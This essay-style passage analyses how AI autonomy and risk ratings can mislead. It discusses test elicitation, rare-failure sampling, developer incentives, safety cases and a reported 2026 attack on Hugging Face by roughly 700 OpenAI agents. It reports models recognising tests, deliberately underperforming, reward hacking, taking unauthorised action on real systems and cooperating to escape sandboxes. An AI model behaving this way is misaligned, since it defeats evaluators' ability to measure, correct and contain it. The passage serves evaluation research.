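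A system can be hard to place on a scale whose levels each combine several dimensions, because it may advance on some and not others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has nine five-level scales comparing AI with human skills, and they show this difficulty. On the problem-solving scale, language models can handle problems put in everyday words, which is a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they can solve are nearer level 1. The social interaction scale puts both ChatGPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2, although ChatGPT has a strong social memory and no body, while AIBO has a body and is worse at solving social problems. These ratings describe systems from 2024, but the same difficulty can arise with later ones.

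### Whether test results reflect ability

A score can be too high or too low, and the size of the error depends on its cause. The discussion so far has assumed that the passes and failures are accurate.

Weak elicitation makes an agent look less capable than it is. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI raised the models' token limit from 10 million to 100 million, and performance improved by up to 59%. The models were the same, and using the higher limit took no special skill. If a pass mark lies between the two results, the agent's level depends on how many tokens the tester allows.

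A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues had models sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. These figures don't measure how much recognising a test changes a model's score. That is harder to establish because it requires comparing the model's behaviour when it does and doesn't suspect a test.

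In its August report, Anthropic treats models' recognition that they are being tested as only a partial problem for its alignment assessments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks it could undermine them quite a bit, and much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. That last point seems right, because a model with something to hide has the most reason to behave well in front of testers. Recognition is therefore a bigger threat to ratings of behaviour than to ratings of ability.

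Models can deliberately underperform by a wide margin when given an incentive to do so. The clearest figure comes from Apollo Research's *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% on arithmetic when the documents it had read described a reward for a high score, and 34% when they stated that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. This result doesn't show how often models underperform deliberately. In 2025, METR looked for strategic underperformance in OpenAI's GPT-5 by having AI review the model's reasoning, and judged it unlikely. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model made METR more confident. These checks are limited because they depend on reasoning that people can read and a candid developer.

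The same review of GPT-5 found many cases of cheating, which pushes scores the other way. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cheating by OpenAI's o3 in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts (under 1%) at a broader set of software tasks. The cheating rate on one test is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another.

Identifying faked successes doesn't fully correct the score. Suppose an agent succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts at the server-rental test, but the tester finds that it faked three of them. Counting those three as failures leaves nine successes, one short of the pass mark. But if faking had been impossible, the agent might have succeeded honestly in two of the three, for a total of 11. The tester should close the loophole and rerun those three attempts.

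One way to notice such errors is to measure an ability by two methods and check whether the results rise and fall together. Mowshowitz gives figures from the August report for an unreleased Anthropic model called Model 2. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5, or about a month of progress. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work without trying to improve its general skills. If so, neither test is wrong, but anyone who had only the index would have missed most of the change that matters for automating research. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register gains, so they no longer help.

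Two figures can look contradictory because they measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up from the best internal model at about 12 times, while METR put the company's at about two. Cotra shows how both could be true. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace might require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Better algorithms also depend on more than researchers' labour. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or four to nine times. As the easy ideas run out, it has to speed up even more, perhaps ten times. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a survey of personal productivity should not be read as a measure of a company's progress.

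### Whether ratings predict anything

A rating that passes all these checks could still be useless for predicting trouble. To test this, someone could collect every autonomy or risk rating published by the end of May 2026, then list which of the rated models took unauthorised action on real systems between June and September. If the ratings are predictive, models with higher ratings should have had more incidents per run. The people collecting the ratings should ideally not know which models had incidents, and they would need to define an incident before counting any.

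A test of whether high ratings predict incidents would have a very small sample. For example, if three of ten rated models were rated high and three of the ten had incidents, the two groups would be identical by chance only once in 120 times, so an exact match would be strong evidence. But if one of the three models with incidents had a low rating, there would be little evidence, because a match at least that close would happen by chance 18% of the time.

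Undisclosed incidents would weaken the evidence in a similar way. If all three high-rated models had incidents, and so did one low-rated model whose developer didn't disclose it, the probability of so close a match by chance would be about 3%, not 0.8%. With two such low-rated models, it would be 8%. Developers may also be unaware of some incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic found 141,006 cases in which a model under evaluation had internet access by mistake, including three incidents of hacking real websites. It found them only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to look back.

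Other problems would remain even with full disclosure. A list of published ratings would probably leave out the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A developer may also respond to a correct high rating with strict safeguards, which may prevent the incidents that would have confirmed the rating. AISI's July runs avoid some of these problems because the safeguards were off and the number of runs is known for every model, but they cover only seven models.

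Many ratings are also too vague to be proved wrong. Two months before the July attack, METR called small rogue deployments plausible in its Frontier Risk Report. Yet Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, titled an essay about it "The Hugging Face attack surprised me", and Platformer quotes Mowshowitz as saying that in fiction it would have been "dismissed as too on the nose". The rating "plausible" did not indicate how surprising such an attack should be. Likewise, a few months without a catastrophe would be expected whether the risk was "very low" or moderate.

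Numerical forecasts are easier to check. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes a forecast by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's estimate of about two suggests that this was too low, and readers can calculate by how much. Evaluators could make their ratings checkable in the same way by attaching a probability to each one, such as a 20% chance that the agent will take unauthorised action on an outside system within six months. The usual penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an incident and 0 for none. For the 20% forecast, the penalty would be 0.64 if the incident happened and 0.04 if it didn't. The average penalty over a few dozen ratings would show whether an evaluator's levels have any predictive value.

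### What checking published scales have had

The OECD's scales have had more scrutiny than most. The organisation's *From PISA to AI* describes an expert group of 30 AI researchers, psychologists, labour economists and assessment specialists, followed by a structured review by 25 researchers. The OECD released a beta version in June 2025 and plans a first full version once it has more feedback and a systematic way of updating the scales.

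This is good evidence that the levels describe sensible things, but it doesn't measure agreement between raters, because experts who work towards a consensus aren't rating separately. The evidence behind the scales is also uneven. Thousands of tests exist for language, but few cover the full complexity of social interaction, and none covers creativity comprehensively. Even in language, a system's level may change when researchers make the tests harder.

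The ratings' age is a bigger problem for anyone using them now. The OECD finalised them in November 2024, seven months before releasing them, so they don't cover the reasoning models that came out afterwards. None of the nine scales rates autonomy itself, though the top of the creativity scale includes intentions and self-assessment.

*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, July 2026) rates autonomy in an unusual sense, as how far a system directs itself, regardless of how capable it is. The scale has six levels, from "dormant" to "sovereign", on seven dimensions such as memory, social behaviour and goal formation. Each system gets one score for when someone is using it and another for when it is idle. To reach level 4 while idle, it must pass the Idle-Gap Test by still doing something of its own accord after a tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event.

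| System | Average level in use | Average level when idle |
|---|---|---|
| Airi, an AI companion | 3.71 | 3.86 |
| Hermes | 2.43 | 1.86 |
| Manus | 2.43 | 0.71 |
| Claude Code | 2.29 | 0.57 |
| Siri | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| ChatGPT | 1.57 | 0.86 |

Presgraves assigned all these levels alone and also developed Airi, the highest-rated system. The paper discloses this and states that "Inter-rater reliability is unknown". It also warns that the averages look more precise than they are. Another weakness of the comparison is that Presgraves rated Airi after about eleven months of direct use, but rated the other five systems mostly from public documents.

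Airi's lead depends heavily on one judgement. Its software wakes at regular intervals, and a scheduled action normally rates only level 2. Presgraves argues that Airi's actions qualify for level 4 because the timer only provides computing time, and Airi's internal state determines how that time is used. Presgraves acknowledges that a rater who rejects this distinction would cap the affected scores at 2. If that applies to all six of Airi's idle scores of 4, its average falls from 3.86 to 2.14, and its lead over Hermes shrinks from 2 levels to about 0.3.

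The published ratings also don't test whether a system that passes the test for one level passes the tests for all the lower levels. The rater records the highest level whose test a system passes and explains why it didn't get the next one, so the rating could miss a failure at a lower level. For example, an agent that reacts to events but can't follow a schedule would get a 3 while idle, even though it fails the test for level 2.

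Presgraves has published the rubric and all the assessments and invites others to re-score the systems. Two new raters would produce 84 pairs of levels, enough to calculate a weighted kappa for each of the two conditions. They should start with the idle scores, and at least one of them should be someone who doubts that running on a timer makes a system autonomous.

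## Where a rating misleads about real risk

A rating can pass every check in the previous section and still mislead a reader about the risk. Suppose two evaluators agree that an agent is at level 2 of the illustrative ladder, and their tests measured its abilities well. Their rating describes one agent in one set-up on one date. The harm the agent might do also depends on how often people run it, what they connect it to, who helps it and who monitors it, none of which the level measures.

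### Rare behaviour and heavy use

Imagine an agent that does something dangerous in one run out of every 100,000. If an evaluator tests it 122 times, the number of runs in AISI's July evaluations, the chance of seeing the behaviour at all is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^122 ≈ 0.12%

The evaluator will almost certainly report no instances of the behaviour. If customers then run the agent a million times, they should expect it about ten times, and the chance that it never happens is about one in 22,000.

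More testing would help, but it soon becomes too expensive. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about 300,000 clean runs to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. Those runs would cost about $50 million at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest cyber range.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes a way to estimate rare failure rates with fewer test runs when a model has had extra training to make its code more secure. The tester reverses the change the training made to the model's output probabilities, so that failures become common enough to count. The tester then measures the failure rate before it starts to level off, and extends a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to estimate the rate in normal use. The model in these experiments only has to complete a single expression, so the line might not stay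 straight for an agent that works for hours.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from the riskiest requests in a test. They estimate each request's probability of producing a harmful response, even if it hasn't produced one yet, and track how the highest probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third. If each further tenfold increase in requests also shrinks it by a third, the riskiest request in 10,000 has a 0.2% chance and the riskiest in 100,000 has a 1.7% chance.

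When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. However, they only tested increases in scale of up to about 1,000-fold, and going from 122 runs to a million is an increase of more than 8,000-fold. Their method also assumes that the test requests resemble those in real use.

Developers can make that assumption more realistic by testing a new model on recent real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that such a simulation would have revealed calculator hacking, a new misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, before release. The paper calls this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour. A one-in-100,000 behaviour would be much harder to catch.

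Until such methods work for agents, evaluators can at least calculate how many cases a clean record could still allow. A clean record in 122 runs rules out only rates above about 2.4%, so there could still be as many as 24,000 cases in a million runs. Sharing incident reports would also help, because real use is a much larger sample than any test. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief from the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, notes that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

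### Old results and newer models

A rating of a particular model version can stay accurate for a long time, but readers often use it as a guide to current models. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, they grow by a factor of 4.7 in eight months. An eight-month-old rating would then describe models whose horizons were just over a fifth as long as those of today's models.

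Estimates of the doubling time also go out of date. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report put the average since 2019 at seven months. By July, the UN panel was using a range of four to seven months, according to GDN Online.

| Age of result | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 8 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
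| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

The imaginary agent used earlier to explain time horizons had a four-hour horizon and a β of 0.7. A later agent with the same β and an 18.7-hour horizon wouldn't necessarily pose 4.7 times the risk, even though its horizon is 4.7 times longer. Its advantage over the first agent depends on how long a harmful project would take a skilled person.

| Length of project | Earlier agent succeeds | Later agent succeeds | Increase |
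|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 99% | 1.05 times |
| 16 hours | 20% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 1,000 hours | 0.4% | 1.8% | 4.7 times |

With a steeper curve (β = 1), the chance of completing a very long project could rise about ninefold. These figures measure only an agent's chance of success if it tries. The risk could stay the same if the later agent is less inclined to cause harm or its operators watch it more closely. It could also rise sharply if the later agent can complete a chain of steps that previously included one impossible step. An old rating is a good reason to test again, but multiplying the old risk by 4.7 would be a mistake.

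### A judgement from February and an attack in July

The best-known judgement on losing control of AI became dated in this way in 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, "but not at levels that would enable loss of control". It also considered long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible", because agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often couldn't adapt to unexpected obstacles. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, which came out in February and covered evidence published before December 2025.

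The attack on Hugging Face began about seven months after that cut-off. In that time, horizons would have doubled at the rate Yoshua Bengio and colleagues gave, or quadrupled at the rate METR later found. The February report, which Bengio chaired, had listed three conditions for losing control: sufficient ability, a tendency to use it harmfully, and an environment that allows it. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

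The attack didn't prove the February judgement wrong, because Bengio and colleagues had defined loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with control either impossible or extremely costly to regain. The agents in July never left OpenAI's servers, and the company could switch them off. The UN panel defines loss of control much more broadly, as a situation in which people can't reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The attack arguably met that definition for several days. Even so, the panel does not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its probability.

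The evidence behind the judgement became outdated faster than the judgement did. Bengio and colleagues had written that the worrying behaviours appeared in rudimentary forms in laboratories, and that models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. By the end of July, agents had broken into a real company, and its staff had needed days to remove them. A policymaker who took "current systems lack the capabilities" to mean that 2026 would pass without serious incidents would have been wrong.

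Bengio and colleagues shouldn't take all the blame for such a reading, since they warned that the relevant abilities were improving and that nobody knew when they would become dangerous. On February 20, Bengio also named long-running agents with access to credentials and the internet as a key emerging risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). The UN panel's preliminary report in July was blunter, and Rudaw quotes it as stating that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". But people repeat a short verdict more often than the warnings around it. The verdict would have remained useful for longer if it had included the date of its evidence and a forecast of when it might stop being true.

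### Defenders, helpers and other agents

A high score can overstate the danger if the test left out obstacles that exist elsewhere. The Zero Energy network had no active defenders, for example, so a model that beats it every time might fail against a company whose security staff respond to the first alert. Physical work can also be an obstacle. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a study in which people without expertise used a leading model to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of people with only the internet. But when 153 people tried multistage work in a real laboratory, AI made no significant difference to how many completed it. The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so newer ones might do better.

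CSIS uses an analogy of ladders and gates to explain why the same model can pose different risks depending on who uses it. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is everything they can use to reach it, including money, expertise, equipment and access. A state or a well-equipped laboratory already has most of the rungs, so a model that adds one more may be enough, while the same model may leave a novice far below the gate.

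The analogy also explains why a low score can understate the danger, since one willing person may supply the only missing rung. Such people probably exist. Bengio and colleagues don't know how common the motives are, but they mention malicious users, people who think humans should have less control over AI, and people so attached to an AI system that they want to free it from restrictions.

An evaluator could address this by reporting two results, such as "level 2 alone; completes the whole chain if a person passes one identity check". CSIS recommends also testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each do with and without the model. This would be expensive for every model, so it makes sense to start with the kind of help that is easiest to find.

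A rating based on tests of single agents can also understate risk, because one agent may get what it lacks from others. Suppose each agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the expected number of escapes is 1.2. If the agents can share discoveries, one success is enough to free all of them, and there is a 70% chance that at least one will succeed. The expected number of escapes rises to about 840, but the rating would be the same in both cases.

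A similar incident occurred at OpenAI in July. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the investigation found about 700 attackers, where people had previously believed there were one or two.

In February, Bengio and colleagues mentioned concerns about agents colluding or failing together, but added that there was little empirical evidence. There is now a very large example, though still no standard test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists adversarial testing of several agents together as a research priority, and describes practices for managing multi-agent systems as less mature than those for single agents. Until better tests exist, a rating should at least include how many agents ran at once and whether they could communicate.

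### Same level, different motives and safeguards

METR divides risk into means, motive and opportunity, but a level of ability covers only means. Here are two imaginary agents, both at level 3.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts an unauthorised action | 1 run in 1,000 | 1 run in 10,000 |
| Share of attempts that monitoring misses | 10% | 1% |
| Missed attempts in a million runs | 100 | 1 |

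Agent A poses a hundred times the risk by this measure, although it is no more capable. The calculation is rough because it treats all attempts as equally serious and equally easy to catch. An agent that rarely misbehaves might do so only when it expects to get away with it, so monitoring would miss a larger share of its attempts.

Training can change a model's behaviour a lot while barely affecting its benchmark scores. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models trained to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet those scores stayed similar. The study didn't test autonomy, but it is a good reason not to assume that two versions of a model rated at the same level will behave alike.

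The same distinction underlies the dispute over whether the tests or the models were to blame in July. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the attack was a failure of corporate oversight and that the UN panel was wrong to treat it mainly as a problem with the model's goals. They worry that this makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery and draws attention away from legal liability. The panel acknowledged overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson, but was more concerned that current training can give agents goals of their own.

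For someone rating the model, the disagreement is about what would happen at other companies. If poor oversight explains most of the attack, the same model would be much safer at a more careful company, but if training explains most of it, even careful companies would face repeated attempts and need to stop every one. Without settling this, the evaluator could help readers at other companies judge their own risk by publishing how often the model oversteps, both with and without the usual safeguards.

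Bengio and colleagues point out that users can more easily remove the safeguards from an open model, and that its developer can't recall it. The rating without safeguards is therefore the one to use for an open model, even if the developer's own version behaves well.

### When crossing a threshold is expensive

A developer whose model crosses a threshold may have to delay a product, pay for stronger security or stop training. The developer also usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides when the evidence is sufficient. It therefore has a reason to word the threshold narrowly and to be slow to conclude that the model has crossed it, and it can do both without lying.

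Suppose a developer could analyse its results in five defensible ways, each with a 30% chance of putting the model below the threshold. If the analyses were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a developer that chooses its method after seeing the results can still pick one that gives a lower rating. To prevent this, the developer can publish its method before it sees the results.

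The clearest documented case of convenient wording is probably the difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts of its research speed-up in August. The public wording made a threshold crossing look less likely, though the difference doesn't show that Anthropic intended to mislead.

There is broader evidence that developers have loosened the duties themselves. Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost". They also criticised frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and xAI had no procedure linking a crossed threshold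 to a decision about release.

The institute campaigns to reduce risks from AI, so readers might expect it to grade strictly. Its evidence also ends on June 3, 2026, before the summer's incidents and the rules that followed. But changes to published pledges are easy to verify, and they don't depend on the reviewers' grades.

Developers mainly answer that a company that stops alone may lose ground to less careful rivals. Bengio and colleagues agree that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to them. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed a pause if other leading companies agree to stop too and everyone can verify it. Developers have also argued that the science is too uncertain to set fixed numbers.

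This is a reasonable defence of making a pause conditional, but a weaker defence of vague findings. A company can state plainly that its model has crossed a threshold and then explain why it will continue. Developers have sometimes announced findings that went against their own interests, as OpenAI did with Astra and Anthropic did in November. Companies don't always give in to the incentive to delay, but outsiders can't tell how often they do, because a crossing that a company never reports leaves no public record.

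The incentive would be weaker if duties increased gradually, so that a small change in the estimate never made a company lose an entire product. Having someone other than the company decide whether a model has crossed the threshold would also help. Governments could do this, but only if outsiders can see the standard they apply. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI and is not releasing it publicly. Keeping test questions secret can stop developers from training on them, but if the standard is secret, the public can't tell what a pass means.

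### Whether safety cases do better

A *safety case* is an evidence-based argument that a particular use of a system is safe. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and aircraft, and OpenAI has adopted the idea for frontier training. An evaluator who assigns an autonomy level describes what an agent can do, while someone writing a safety case has to argue that nothing unacceptable will happen when the agent is used as planned.

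A safety case for running thousands of agents on ExploitGym, for example, might have made four claims:

- the agents can't reach the internet
- they can't communicate with one another
- staff will notice if either claim turns out to be false
- staff will then stop the test in time

The alert on June 27 contradicted the second claim, and the decision to let that test continue contradicted the fourth. If OpenAI had written the claims down with a rule that the test must stop if any proved false, the on-call staff would have had less to interpret. A level couldn't have reduced the need for interpretation, because the agents' ability hadn't changed.

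Safety cases also cover the gaps described above more naturally, because they have to include the number of runs, the people involved and the safeguards for their argument to hold. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, calls for assurance "covering both the AI itself and the system around it", which is closer to a safety case than to a level on a scale.

The main weakness of safety cases is that a persuasive argument can be wrong. An RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people responsible for it assumed that a plane with decades of service was safe anyway. An AI developer with a finished model and a release date could easily make a similar assumption.

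A well-organised document may also make its conclusion seem more certain than it is. If an argument depends on four independent claims and reviewers are 95% sure of each, they can be only about 81% sure of the conclusion. Extra safeguards help if any one of them would be enough, but much less if an agent could defeat them all in the same way.

Safety cases are therefore better than levels for deciding whether to go ahead with a particular use, but worse for comparing models or tracking progress, because two companies may write about different uses and divide their arguments differently. Safety cases also still need tests of ability, because a developer can't argue that an agent is too weak to escape without something like a level. Once the agent is strong enough to escape, the argument has to rest on its motives or the safeguards. The incentive problem remains, since the developer usually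 writes the case. An outside reviewer assigned to find false claims would help more than a longer document.

### What a published rating should state

Most of these mistakes are easier to avoid if the rating includes facts that readers would otherwise have to guess. The example below is for an imaginary agent.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Result | Ability 2; no unauthorised action seen in 122 runs |
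| System version | Model version 4.1 with its standard agent software, tested on December 1, 2026 |
| Set-up | One agent at a time, 100 million tokens per run, no defenders |
| Help | Completes the whole chain if a person passes one identity check |
| Evidence condition | Constrained for every step completed; operation for more than a week never tested |
| Safeguards | Refusals and monitoring switched off for the test; both on for customers |
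| Scale | Rates below 2.4% not ruled out; a million runs a month expected |
| Expiry | March 19, 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, permissions or number of agents changes |

The expiry date depends on how much growth in models' horizons a reader will accept before treating the result as a poor guide to current models. The result lasts 3.6 months (one doubling time) if the limit is a doubling, and about two months if it is a 50% increase. The other triggers for reassessment apply to the rated version itself, which can suddenly become more dangerous if someone gives it access to a bank account. CSIS similarly recommends reassessment after any material change in a model's performance.

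A developer concerned that some of these entries would help attackers or competitors can leave out the details of a successful attack and still state that there were no defenders. If it has to withhold evidence that affects the level, it should say so and let an outside evaluator see that evidence.

Outsiders need more than the form itself to check its entries, especially after an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases. For a deeper investigation, developers could retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. This would take much longer than filling in the table, so METR also suggests a narrower first investigation to give the public the basic facts quickly.
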